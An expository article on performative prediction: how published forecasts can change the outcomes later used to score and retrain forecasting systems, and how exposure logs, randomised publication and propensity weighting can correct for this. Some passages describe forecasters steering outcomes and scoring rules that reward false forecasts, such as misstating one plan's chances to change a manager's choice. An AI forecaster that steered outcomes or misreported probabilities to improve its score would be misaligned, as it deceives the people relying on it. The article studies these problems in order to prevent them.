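# Recording who saw a forecast, so that outcomes it may have influenced can be kept out of retraining

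## How a published forecast can change the outcome it is scored on

A forecasting system assigns a probability to a future event, such as a 35% chance that a ferry line will close by the end of June. After that date, someone records whether the line closed. The system's operators can use this record, called the *outcome label*, to score the forecast and to train the next version of the system. Both uses rest on the usually unstated assumption that people reading the forecast did not affect whether the line closed. This kind of assumption is safe for a forecast of tomorrow's temperature, but it may fail for a ferry line, because passengers who hear that closure is likely may book elsewhere, and a line short of passengers is more likely to close.

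Economists studied this problem long before computer scientists did. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace it to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was hopeless because any forecast with enough authority and reach would alter the activity it predicted. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which have no causal effect, from public ones, which can change events. They and Herbert Simon also partly answered Morgenstern: they showed that if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast will still come true after it is published.

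Machine learning researchers began studying the subject in 2020, under the name performative prediction. *Outcome performativity* is the narrower case in which a prediction changes the outcome it predicts. Kim and Perdomo (2022) were among the first to use the term, in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*.

### From question to retraining

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a system that forecasts, waits for the answers and retrains itself every day. The paper gives a concrete example of nearly every step in a forecasting pipeline.

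1. Someone poses a question. FutureWorld gathers candidate events from 72 websites, turns them into yes-or-no questions (one asks about the highest temperature in Dallas on a given day) and keeps 500 of roughly 2,000.
2. The system makes a forecast. At 20:00 a language-model agent takes up each question, searches the web at least once and states a probability.
3. The operator publishes the forecast. Han and colleagues describe no such step, since theirs is a research loop, but a forecasting service sends its numbers to clients, readers or trading programs.
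4. The event happens or fails to happen.
5. Someone settles the question by establishing what happened. FutureWorld looks the answers up at 20:30 the next day. Over five days it found none for about 36% of questions, and it discarded those.
6. The answer becomes a label, 1 for yes and 0 for no, stored beside the forecast.
7. The system retrains. A formula turns forecast and label into a reward, the training program adjusts the model to earn more of it, and the updated model takes the next batch of questions.

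A forecast can influence the outcome between its publication and the event. If it does, even a carefully settled and correct label will describe an outcome that the forecast helped to produce. A smaller risk arises at settlement, if whoever judges the question has seen the forecast and favours it. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, removed that risk by using a separate language model, without access to the forecasts, as the judge. This protects the judgement but does not correct for a forecast's effect on the event itself.

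*When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review by Fybish and Susnjak (2025), opens with an example of a self-fulfilling forecast in bank lending. A bank's model predicts that an applicant is likely to default, the bank charges a higher interest rate to cover the risk, and the heavier payments push the applicant into default. To illustrate the effect on retraining with invented numbers, suppose that 10% of a certain kind of borrower default at the ordinary interest rate and 20% at the higher one. If the model forecasts 20%, the bank charges the higher rate and 20% default, so the forecast matches the outcome exactly. A model retrained on those outcomes will keep forecasting 20%, and the data will never show that only 10% would have defaulted at the ordinary interest rate.

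A forecast can defeat itself by prompting people to prevent the outcome it predicts. Some US school districts forecast which students will graduate and spend money on those with poor odds, an example that *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) takes from Kim and Perdomo. Suppose that 40% of students with a certain record graduate without help and 70% graduate with it. A forecast of 40% brings help, so 70% graduate, and the forecast looks badly wrong even though it was right about what would have happened without it. Retraining raises the forecast to 70%. If the school then withdraws its help, 40% graduate, and the next retraining lowers the forecast to 40% again. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that the school wants its forecasts to have this effect, but that it still complicates training and evaluation.

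The lending case is harder to detect from forecasts and labels alone, because a self-fulfilling forecast looks accurate, while a self-defeating one leaves a visible error. Fybish and Susnjak give a much graver example, in which a forecast that a patient will probably die can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies.

### How scoring treats influence

Forecasters are usually graded by a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives them their best expected score when they state the probability they actually believe. The two common ones are the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), and the log score, the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened.

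FutureWorld trains on the Brier score, and Turtel and colleagues train on the log score. Both scores are calculated from only the forecast and the label, regardless of how the label came to be a 1 or a 0.

A line of algebra shows why this matters. If a forecaster states probability p for an event whose true probability is q, the expected Brier penalty is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term (p − q)² is the forecaster's error, which is zero when p equals q. The term q(1 − q) is the uncertainty of the event itself, which is largest when q is 50% and zero when the outcome is certain. If q is fixed, a forecaster can improve the expected score only by moving p closer to q. When q depends on p, however, a forecast can also improve the score by making the outcome more certain. For example, an accurate forecast of 50% on an even-odds event has an expected Brier penalty of 0.25, while a forecast of 90%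 that itself raises the event's probability to 90% has a much lower expected penalty of 0.09.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner make the same split for predictive models in general. They write a model's error after release as its error on the data before release plus the change in error caused by the model's effect on the data. They call reducing the first term *learning* and reducing the second *steering*. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, Rubi and Johannes give the example of a highly trusted system that forecasts the stock market. People buy if it predicts a rise and sell if it predicts a fall, which moves prices in the predicted direction. Either forecast comes true, so accuracy alone cannot decide between them.

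Forecasts can distort the outcomes used as labels without the model having any aim of steering them. This happens at the bank, whose model is only fitted to recorded defaults. Whether training could produce a model that steers outcomes on purpose is a separate question.

### Past events and events settled during use

Much current training avoids the problem by using events that are already over. Turtel and colleagues trained a model on 5,120 questions with forecast dates between July 2024 and January 2025, showing it only news published before each date and scoring it against known answers. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) describes a similar exercise on more than 2,100 settled questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. The trained forecaster did not exist when these events happened, so it cannot have influenced them. Turtel and colleagues call their outcomes independent of the model, which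 is correct for this kind of training. They add that they did not evaluate feedback loops after deployment.

However, this independence covers only the model's own forecasts. Polymarket's odds were public while its questions were open, and some of the people reading them may have been able to affect the outcomes. Rubi and Johannes also argue that historical data leave open what the model will do once its predictions have effects, because the data contain no case in which its prediction affected the outcome. The model might forecast what will actually happen, or what would have happened if it had made no prediction.

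When a model is retrained after release, its forecasts may have influenced the new labels, because these come from events that settled while the model, or an earlier version of it, was in use. This applies even if the version has changed. If clients used version 2's forecasts throughout the spring and version 3 trains on that spring's outcomes, version 3's labels include any effect version 2 had on them. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) cites earlier work which found that, where people relied too heavily on a model's predictions, its false positive rate rose once it trained on data it had made predictions on.

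The main attraction of retraining on live events is that the answers cannot leak, because they don't exist yet. A model that trains on past events may find the result through its search tool or in its own memory, and developers have to filter for that. Moving to live questions removes this risk but introduces the risk that forecasts influence the outcomes. This tradeoff is probably a good one in FutureWorld, which uses small research models and many questions like the one about the temperature in Dallas. Retraining a widely read forecasting service in the same way would be much harder to defend without some record of who had read which forecasts.

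### A record of exposure and its two uses

For each forecast, FutureWorld stores the question, the time, the agent's searches and their results, the stated probability, the time set for looking up the answer, the outcome and the reward. These records are enough for training, but they don't include who saw the forecast, so they can't be used to tell whether it influenced the outcome.

*Exposure* means that a forecast reaches a person or system that could act on it before the event settles. An exposure log is the record of which forecast went out, to whom, when, through which channel and with what probability. This last probability is the *propensity*, the chance, fixed before the choice was made, that the operator would show the forecast. It has nothing to do with how likely the event is. For the ferry line, a minimal record might look like this (the details are invented):

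| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Forecast | No. 2081: ferry line closes by 30 June 2026, probability 0.35 |
| Recipients | 412 subscribers to a travel newsletter |
| Time | 3 March 2026, 07:00 |
| Channel | Email |
| Propensity | 0.80, set before a random draw decided whether to send |

Suppose the line closes on 18 May and the operator enters the result on 2 June. The label "closed" now needs *provenance metadata*, a record of where the label came from, including which forecasts were in circulation before the event settled. Here the metadata would show that forecast 2081 reached subscribers 76 days before the line closed.

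The two dates in that example are easy to confuse, and real data sets do not always include both. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) presents probabilities from three AI forecasting companies beside those of experts and of Metaculus, a public forecasting platform. Its status labels use the date Metaculus recorded each result, which can be later than the event. An operator using such dates would count a subscriber who opened the email on 25 May as exposed, even though the ferries had stopped a week earlier.

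The operator can use the log in one of two ways. The simpler is to drop the label. The forecast went out before the line closed, so the closure stays out of the training set. The operator needs to know only that someone saw the forecast. However, readers tend to want forecasts on questions that matter to them, so a training set without exposed cases will lean towards questions that few people care about.

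Alternatively, the operator can still train only on forecasts that nobody saw, but weight each one by one divided by its probability of being withheld. The ferry forecast was published, but it had a 20% chance of being withheld. If it had been withheld, its label would have counted five times, to represent itself and four similar questions whose forecasts were published. The label for an obscure question whose forecast is withheld half the time would count twice. This reweighting restores the original mix of questions, on average. It requires the propensity as well as a record of whether anyone saw the forecast, and it fails for any kind of question whose forecast is always published, because there are no unseen cases to weight. Random withholding is also the basis of the counterfactual oracle, a proposed system that learns only from the answers it kept hidden.

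### The standing of AI forecasters

This mattered little in practice while AI forecasts were poor, because few people had reason to act on them. AI forecasts have since improved quickly. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on Metaculus. The bots trailed by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026, and by 0.26 in summer 2026, which is statistically a tie (p = 0.935). Individually, four of the ten professionals still ranked above every bot.

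Other comparisons also suggest that AI systems now forecast about as well as the best humans. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported in September that an AI had won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reported in October that AI systems had taken the top two places. By July, several systems on ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026) gives scores of 68.8 for the best AI systems and 68.9 for a typical superforecaster, on a scale where 50 is an uninformative forecast and 100 is a perfect one. The superforecaster score comes from 2024 forecasts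 on different questions, so the parity is an estimate.

Price matters as much as accuracy to whether a forecast influences its outcome. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, while an AI forecaster can answer almost any question immediately. Alexander expects that if such systems learn to forecast AI progress well, they could soon inform decisions on AI policy and grants. A forecast that helps decide where a grant goes can clearly affect the outcome it predicts.

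*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) includes a start-up founder's claim that the company's AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, another prediction market. Anyone trading on such forecasts has good reason to keep them secret, but the trades still shift the market's odds, which anyone can read.

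## Causal theory: what must be recorded to separate influence from the event

Good calibration, the usual measure of a forecaster's track record, is no evidence that its published forecasts leave outcomes unchanged. A forecaster is calibrated if about 70% of the events it gives a 70% chance happen, and likewise for every other percentage. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a forecaster can always learn to be calibrated, however strongly or erratically outcomes react to its forecasts, provided it may choose its forecasts partly at random.

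A forecaster's record can look accurate even when its forecasts determined every outcome. In a stylised example adapted from *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025), a government orders social distancing whenever the published chance of a large outbreak is above 50%. The outbreak always happens without distancing and never happens with it. No single forecast can be right, because a high one prevents the outbreak and a low one lets it happen. But if a forecaster picks at random between 49% and 51%, outbreaks follow about half of its forecasts, so its record looks perfect when the forecasts are rounded to the nearest ten points.

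An outbreak followed every forecast of 49% and no forecast of 51%. The forecaster chose between the two numbers at random, so the difference must come from the forecasts' influence, not the state of the epidemic. An analyst who had only the rounded forecasts, or only the outcomes, would have missed this influence.

### Two paths from the features to the outcome

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, worked out when recorded data can separate a forecast's influence from an event's other causes. Their causal diagram starts with the features, X, which are the facts the forecaster uses. For a ferry line, these might be its bookings, debts and fuel costs. The features affect the outcome, Y, along two paths:

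- X → Y. Weak bookings leave the line short of money.
- X → prediction → Y. Weak bookings produce a gloomy forecast, which drives more passengers away.

The quantity they want to estimate is

E[Y | X = x, do(prediction = p)],

which is the average outcome for cases with features x if someone stepped in and set the prediction to p. The "do" distinguishes this from the average outcome among cases that happened to receive p. Ferry lines with a 60% forecast probably close more often than lines with a 10% forecast, but mainly because the forecaster gives 60% to lines in worse shape. *Actions Have Consequences* makes the same point about testing for influence. Comparing what follows a forecaster's high and low predictions can't settle the matter, because the forecaster based those predictions on the features.

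An operator who knew how a given prediction affects outcomes for a given kind of case could use a new model's forecasts to estimate the outcomes before releasing it. This effect stays the same when the forecaster changes, even though the relationship between features and outcomes changes every time.

The diagram assumes that forecasts leave the features unchanged, that a model affects an outcome only through the number it gives, that each case responds only to its own forecast, and that no hidden cause affects both the prediction and the outcome. The last assumption is hard to meet for a language-model agent that searches the news. If the agent and the ferry line's creditors both read an article about the line's debts, an analyst without a record of the article will attribute its effect to the forecast. The searches that FutureWorld stores would help here.

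Operators who retrain a forecaster often want to know what would have happened if they had published nothing. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024), in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, add a variable to the causal diagram for whether the operator publishes the prediction. The target then becomes E[Y | X, do(not published)]. In their simulation, as in the school example, a model's warnings lead people to prevent bad outcomes, a model retrained on the good results stops warning, and the bad outcomes return.

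Boeken and colleagues (2024) show that data from periods with published forecasts aren't enough to determine what would have happened without publication, unless further assumptions are made. The two remedies are to randomise publication or to measure additional variables that account for its whole effect. Daily cancellations could be enough if the forecast harms the ferry line only through cancellations, but the operator would also need to have measured them in a period without forecasts.

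### The cost of leaving the forecast out

Proposition 1 in Mendler-Dünner and colleagues gives the price of ignoring influence. It assumes that the outcome is some function of the features plus a times the published forecast, where a is the strength of the influence. An analyst trains a model on features and outcomes while an old forecaster is in use, and the model absorbs the old forecaster's influence along with everything else. The operator then switches to a new forecaster. For each case, the analyst's model is now wrong by a times the difference between the old forecast and the new one. Under squared loss, its excess error is therefore

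a² × (mean squared difference between the two forecasters' predictions).

For other well-behaved loss functions the proposition gives an upper and a lower bound of the same form.

If a = 0.5, a forecast ten points higher makes the event five points more likely. If the two forecasters also typically differ by 0.2, the excess error is 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01, which is the Brier penalty for being ten points off on every question. Collecting more data under the old forecaster doesn't reduce this error. The error quadruples if either the influence or the difference between the forecasters doubles.

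The error disappears if forecasts have no influence, or if the new forecaster agrees with the old one. They can agree when repeated retraining converges, so that each new model reproduces the last. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such a stable point to an echo chamber. The operator sees no reason in the data to change the model, but also can't tell from the data whether a different model would do better on the outcomes it would produce.

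### Why logging the forecast is necessary but not enough

Suppose that 40% of ferry lines with weak bookings close, and that nobody kept the forecasts. The same 40% may have closed whatever the forecast, or 22.5% would have closed if the forecast had been zero, and a published forecast of 35% with a = 0.5 added the other 17.5 points. The features and outcomes are equally consistent with both explanations. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues use the language of medical trials to explain that the effect of a treatment can't be estimated if nobody recorded the treatment.

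An operator with a simple formula and its old inputs could recompute the missing forecasts. This is unlikely to work for a language-model agent, because the web pages it searched have changed since, so the operator has to log each forecast when sending it to readers.

Even a complete log may not be enough to identify the effect of a prediction. Proposition 3 shows that the data can't identify it if the forecaster is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same prediction for the same features. Every line with these weak bookings received 35%, so the log contains no line with the same bookings and a forecast of 10% to compare them with. A model that attributes the closures to the bookings alone and a model that attributes some of them to the forecast would both fit the recorded data perfectly. Their predictions would differ only after a new forecaster gave those lines a different number.

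Statisticians call this a lack of overlap. In an exposure log, overlap means that every kind of case had some chance of being shown a forecast and some chance of not being shown one. For estimating how outcomes respond to different forecasts, it means that every kind of case had some chance of receiving each forecast. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found three conditions under which the effect of the prediction becomes identifiable.

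### Randomised forecasts

The most dependable condition is randomness in the forecasts. By Proposition 4, an operator can work out the effects of a new forecaster if, for every kind of case, the old one had some chance of making the same prediction as the new one. If the operator adds noise that can take any value, the data will cover every future model, but noise of at most five points covers only models whose predictions stay within five points of the old one's. Some organisations already add noise to published numbers to protect privacy, and that noise would also work here.

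Randomising the number shows how outcomes respond to a forecast of 35% rather than 45%, while randomising whether the forecast is published shows what happens when readers see no forecast.

Randomisation is harder to use for world events because each happens once. A lender issues thousands of forecasts about similar borrowers, while a forecaster of a presidential election gets one outcome under one published forecast. To learn from randomisation, the operator has to pool that election with other events and assume that the recorded features capture how they differ. Operators may also refuse to randomise. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues mention users' welfare and the commercial value of the forecast as reasons, and note that regulation prevents lenders from setting interest rates at random. Operators will probably be most reluctant when the forecast matters most, which is also when it is most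 likely to influence the outcome.

Accidental randomness can sometimes substitute for deliberate randomization. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues give the example of two students of equal ability who get different test scores by luck, and so get different predictions. Polling error might similarly produce different forecasts for two equally close elections. But the analyst needs to know how large the error usually is, and a misleading poll can affect voters directly as well as through the forecast.

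### Forecasters more complex than the events

Proposition 5 relies on two assumptions instead of randomness. The forecaster must be more complex than the direct relationship between features and outcomes, and the forecast's effect must simply add to the features' effect.

The paper's example has a single feature x, with a straight-line direct effect and a forecaster that includes a squared term. In numbers chosen for illustration, let

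Y = 0.3x + 0.5p, with forecasts p = x² + 0.2x.

Substituting the forecast into the first equation gives Y = 0.5x² + 0.4x. An analyst who knows that the direct effect is a straight line fits Y = bx + cp, which equals cx² + (b + 0.2c)x. The squared terms match only if c = 0.5, and b must then be 0.3, so the analyst recovers both effects. If the forecast were also a straight line, say p = 0.2x, Y would equal 0.4x. The analyst could not then distinguish b = 0.3 and c = 0.5 from b = 0.4 and c = 0, where the forecast has no influence.

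The method works only if all the curvature in the outcomes comes from the forecast. If forecasts had no influence and outcomes followed 0.5x² + 0.4x on their own, the data would be identical, and the analyst would wrongly report an influence of 0.5.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues are fairly optimistic that this condition holds, because modern models tend to be more complex than the relationships they describe. Their reasoning seems less convincing for world events, which developers use large models to forecast because the events are complicated. The better a forecaster matches the true relationship, the harder it is to separate the forecast's influence from the event.

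### Forecasts that come in steps

Proposition 6 covers predictions that take only a few values. For example, a service might call a ferry line's closure "likely" when its internal estimate is above 50% and "unlikely" otherwise. Lines at 49% and 51% are nearly identical, but readers see opposite words. If closures jump at the cut-off while bookings and debts change smoothly, the word must have caused the jump. Economists call this method regression discontinuity.

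Estimating a forecast's influence from the jump at a cut-off requires continuous features whose direct effect is smooth. The effects of the features and the forecast must also be additive. Without that last assumption, the operator can estimate the influence only near the cut-off, and learns little about the effect of moving a forecast from 5% to 20%.

Some outcomes jump at a threshold with or without a forecast. For example, a party that needs 5% of the vote to enter parliament gains a great deal from the one vote that takes it to 5%. Other people may also act at the same cut-off as the forecast, as when an insurer withdraws cover from any line whose risk it puts above 50%. Most forecasting services also publish percentages instead of words. Rounding to a whole percent makes the forecast discrete, but with a = 0.5 each step changes the event's probability by only half a percentage point,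 which would take an enormous number of events to detect.

### Tests on census data

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these conditions on 195,665 records from a 2018 census survey in California, with features such as age, education and occupation. The features were real, but the researchers generated the predictions and outcomes so that they could set the strength of the influence. They fitted one forecaster to the real incomes and another to randomly shuffled incomes, which made the two disagree widely. They generated the training outcomes under the first forecaster's predictions and the test outcomes under the second's. They compared a model given only the features with one also given the recorded prediction.

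With a deterministic linear forecaster, adding the recorded prediction made the results worse. In the training data, the prediction was almost identical to the direct effect of the features, so the model learned to rely on the prediction alone. It estimated the outcome as (1 + a) times the prediction, where a is the strength of influence. When the second forecaster took over, the prediction no longer carried the information about income, so the model's error was high at every value of a, even zero. The features-only model did better, though its error grew with a. The algebra of the example implies that, ignoring random noise, its typical error at a = 0.5 was half that of the model with the recorded prediction.

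The researchers then separately tried adding random noise to the first forecaster's predictions, giving the forecaster squared terms, and rounding its predictions to four values. In each case, the model with the recorded prediction did about as well as a model trained directly on data from the second forecaster, while the features-only model's error remained.

Even slight noise was enough with 200,000 training examples. With 5,000, errors became larger and more variable as the new forecaster differed more from the old one, so the paper recommends changing a deployed model gradually. Collections of world-event questions are often closer to 5,000 (Turtel and colleagues trained on 5,120), and their questions are much less alike than census records.

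Further tests used two more data sets, on travel times and credit, with a model that was deliberately the wrong kind. Including the recorded prediction still improved accuracy at almost every strength of influence, but leaving it out did slightly better when influence was very weak. An operator should therefore log every forecast but consider carefully whether to use the logged forecasts in the next model.

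All of these experiments used influence constructed to follow the diagram. They are good evidence that the methods work when the diagram is right, but they can't show that it is right for any real forecasting service.

### Forecasts that affect other events

The assumption that each case responds only to its own forecast is doubtful for people who talk to one another. As an invented example, suppose that raising a person's forecast by ten points raises their outcome by five points, and raising their neighbours' forecasts by ten points raises it by another two. An experiment that changes one person's forecast at a time will find an effect of five points, but a full release changes everyone's forecast, so its effect is seven. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that data from a full release can recover the seven-point effect if neighbours receive the same forecasts as each other and one of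 the three conditions above holds.

A forecast can also influence events other than the one it predicts. A published forecast that one bank will fail may lead depositors to withdraw their money from a second bank. If the operator withheld its forecast about the second bank, the log would list that bank as unexposed, and its failure would enter the training set as if no forecast had influenced it. To catch this, a log would need to link related questions as well as record who saw each forecast.

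### Forecasting the outcome given the response

Boeken and colleagues (2025) propose making forecasts conditional on how people respond, so that the forecast's influence no longer matters. For the stylised epidemic, the forecaster publishes a 100% chance of an outbreak without distancing and a 0% chance with it, and both are correct whatever the government does.

The operator must therefore record, with each label, the response that occurred, such as whether the government ordered distancing, and use that label to train only the forecast for that response. In the ideal case, readers can affect the outcome only through the recorded response, so the operator doesn't need to know who read the forecast.

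Boeken and colleagues prove that the causal diagram guarantees a correct forecast only if the forecast and the outcome have no remaining connection once the response is known. If some people read the forecast and stay at home before the government acts, the forecast also influences the outcome through a path that bypasses the government's response. Hidden common causes are also a problem. A government that orders distancing partly because of confidential hospital data will do so in the worst outbreaks, which makes distancing look less effective than it is. For a ferry line, the response would have to include the decisions of passengers, creditors and staff. Conditional forecasts therefore look most promising where nearly all of the influence passes through a single known decision-maker.

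Forecasts that influence events also create a problem with scoring. In an example that the paper adapts from earlier work, an event has a 50% chance under one plan and a 25% chance under another. A manager who wants the event to happen picks the plan with the higher forecast. Honest forecasts lead the manager to the 50% plan, with an expected Brier penalty of 0.25. If the forecaster falsely gives that plan a 20% chance, the manager picks the other one. The accurate 25% forecast for that plan has an expected penalty of only about 0.19. Because nobody tries the better plan, there is no outcome to check the false forecast against. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't rule out such incentives in general.

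They offer two remedies. The operator can reward the forecaster mainly for how well the manager's decision turns out, with a small bonus for accuracy. Or the operator can estimate how inherently uncertain the event was and subtract that from the penalty, so that the forecaster gains nothing by steering towards predictable events. The estimate needs at least two comparable outcomes for each response, which are again easier to get for borrowers than for elections.

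A simpler alternative is to forecast only the near future. Boeken and colleagues mention a group of Covid forecasters who kept to short horizons so that policymakers had little time to react.

### When only part of the world has seen the forecasts

Operators often try a system on some users first. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) ask how well a model retrained on data from such a trial will work for everyone else. Their example is an employment agency that tests a model in Bavaria, where it sends people with a high predicted risk of long-term unemployment to job training. The trial changes the Bavarian data, but the agency wants a model for all of Germany.

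The paper proves upper limits on the error. One part of the limit shrinks as the sample grows. Another part grows with the share of the sample that changed in response to the predictions, and extra data doesn't reduce it unless that share falls. So the more people the agency helps, the less reliably it can learn from their outcomes.

The researchers illustrate this with 60,147 German residents who lost their jobs in 2012. Within 14 days, at least one recorded feature had changed for 1,816 of them, or 3%. The theory then guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the retrained model's true error exceeds its training error by no more than 0.30 on the log-loss scale. The 3% who changed account for 0.29 of that 0.30. For comparison, a forecaster who gives every event a 50% chance has a log loss of 0.69.

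The figure is so large partly because the method is cautious and allows for the 3% to have changed as much as the range of the data permits. The actual error could be much smaller. However, the figure assumes that nobody outside the trial reacts to the predictions. Once the agency releases the model nationally, others may react too, and in the paper's worst case they defy the predictions while people in the trial fulfil them. The calculation also treats every change within the sample as a response to the predictions. Rodemann and colleagues call the calculation an illustration, because a real application would need historical records of predictions, which are usually unavailable. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues had complained about the same lack of records in 2022.

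They advise using the model trained before the trial for new cases, and using the trial data to estimate how strongly people respond. This approach has the best guarantee in their framework, but the framework doesn't allow for the world changing for other reasons. A model that forecasts world events would soon be out of date if it never trained on anything after its release.

Stronger assumptions give more encouraging results. Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025), in *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity*, show that any class of yes-or-no prediction rules that is learnable without influence remains learnable under certain forms of it, including linear shifts in the labels. To rely on this result, the operator would have to know that the influence takes one of those forms.

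### When only some labels are available

An operator who drops every exposed outcome is left with labels for only some cases. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, study a similar problem in lending, where the bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. They prove that retraining on the visible labels alone can push a model as far from the correct one as the permitted range of models allows, even if predictions have no influence.

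Their proof uses an example in which everybody would repay. Nine in ten applicants belong to group A and the rest to group B. The model has one adjustable number, which can't be negative, and increasing it raises B's predicted chance of repaying and lowers A's. With labels for all applicants, the best setting is zero, where the model gives everyone a 50% chance of repaying. But any setting above zero leads the bank to lend only to B. The bank then sees only repaid loans from B, and retraining pushes the number to its maximum. If the maximum is 5, the model gives A less than a 1% chance of repaying.

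A forecasting service that drops every exposed outcome trains mostly on questions few readers care about, and it could be just as wrong about the popular ones.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose keeping the cases without labels and giving each a range of plausible probabilities. They then train the model to minimise a cautious estimate of its error over that range. If similar cases have similar probabilities, labels from earlier rounds narrow the ranges. In a lending simulation with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds, the average width of the range fell from 1 to about 0.08, and the method performed almost as well as one that saw every label. Training only on accepted applicants produced a model further from the correct one. A standard statistical correction failed completely, probably because it relies on overlap and the bank's fixed cut-off gave some applicants no chance of a loan.

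The method requires knowing how quickly the probability of repayment can change between similar applicants, and under a fixed cut-off the researchers can't learn this from accepted applicants alone. In the main simulation, they assumed they knew it. In a further test, they estimated it by granting loans to a small number of applicants at random.

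## Statistical theory: excluding or reweighting exposed outcomes

A forecasting service can withhold some forecasts at random, much as Valdrighi and colleagues granted some loans at random. With random withholding, exclusion and reweighting can each be written as a short formula.

For question i, let eᵢ be the logged probability that the operator would publish the forecast. Let Wᵢ be 1 if the operator withheld it and 0 otherwise, and let Yᵢ be 1 if the answer was yes and 0 if it was no. *Exclusion* drops the published questions and averages the rest:

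Σ WᵢYᵢ / Σ Wᵢ.

*Inverse propensity weighting* also counts each withheld question 1/(1 − eᵢ) times, and divides by the number of questions the operator started with, n:

(1/n) Σ WᵢYᵢ / (1 − eᵢ).

Both formulas estimate how often the answer is yes. To train a forecaster, the operator replaces Yᵢ with the penalty for the forecaster's answer to question i, such as the Brier penalty, and adjusts the forecaster to reduce the average.

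### An example with 1,000 questions

Suppose a service forecasts 500 prominent questions and 500 obscure ones, and publishing a forecast makes "yes" more likely for both kinds. All the numbers are invented, and for now we assume the random draws come out exactly as expected.

| | Prominent | Obscure |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of publication | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Published questions | 450, of which 80% yes | 50, of which 30% yes |
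| Withheld questions | 50, of which 60% yes | 450, of which 20% yes |
| Weight of each withheld question | 10 | 1.11 |

If no forecasts had been published, 60% of the prominent questions and 20% of the obscure ones would have ended in yes, or 40% overall. An operator who pools all the outcomes finds 495 yeses in 1,000, or 49.5%. Excluding the exposed outcomes leaves 30 + 90 = 120 yeses among 500 questions, or 24%. Weighting those remaining outcomes gives (30 × 10 + 90 × 1.11)/1,000, or 40%.

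Excluding the exposed outcomes gives an estimate that is off by 16 points, while keeping them without adjustment gives one that is off by only 9.5. Exclusion removes the forecasts' influence, but it also raises the obscure share of the set from 50% to 90%.

### Why the weighted average is unbiased

Let Yᵢ(0) be the outcome that question i would have without publication. The operator withholds the forecast with probability 1 − eᵢ, in which case the question adds Yᵢ(0)/(1 − eᵢ) to the sum. Otherwise it adds nothing. On average it therefore adds

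(1 − eᵢ) × Yᵢ(0)/(1 − eᵢ) + eᵢ × 0 = Yᵢ(0).

The average over all questions is then the rate at which they would resolve yes if no forecasts were published. The size and direction of the forecasts' influence don't matter, because the sum excludes the outcomes of questions whose forecasts were published.

The argument holds only if the logged eᵢ is the probability used in the draw and is below 1. It also assumes no hidden cause affects both publication and the outcome. Choosing which forecasts to publish with a random-number generator ensures this, but leaving the choice to an editor may not. If an editor holds back the 50 prominent forecasts whose events look least likely, and only 30% of those events happen, the weighted average falls to 25% even though the operator still publishes 90% of the prominent forecasts.

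Finally, a forecast published for one case must not affect the outcome of another. If published forecasts about some prominent questions raise the yes rate from 60% to 65% among prominent questions whose forecasts were withheld, the weighted average rises to 42.5%. A similar error occurs when readers see a forecast but the log doesn't record them.

In *Fixed-Horizon Self-Normalized Inference for Adaptive Experiments via Martingale AIPW/DML with Logged Propensities*, Saco (2026) states equivalent conditions for experiments whose treatment probabilities change as results come in. Saco separates conditions that an auditor can check against the log, such as whether every case had some chance of each treatment, from assumptions about the world, such as the absence of leakage.

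### Origins in search advertising

In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) applied weights of this kind, which statisticians had long used, to a learning system that shapes its own data. They studied ads on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, where an ad had to reach a minimum score, called a reserve, to appear above the search results. For five weeks the researchers multiplied the reserves by a random number on each page, recorded the number, and collected 22 million pages. They then reweighted those pages to estimate how a different reserve would have changed the number of ads shown, the number of clicks and the revenue.

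They also ran a separate group of pages with reserves about 18% lower, and the measured results closely matched the estimates. The randomisation slightly increased the number of ads above the search results but had no significant effect on clicks or revenue. This is strong evidence that the method works when cases are plentiful and the system draws its own random numbers. However, they deliberately left out of the estimates how users and advertisers would react to a lasting change in the reserves, and a forecasting service can't ignore such reactions so easily.

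Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, used the same weights to train new systems. The running system saves the probability of each choice it makes, and the training program looks for a new system with the lowest reweighted loss. A candidate that often makes choices the old system rarely made has a very noisy estimate and may win by luck, so they add a penalty for noise and minimise

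(reweighted loss) + λ × √(variance / n),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

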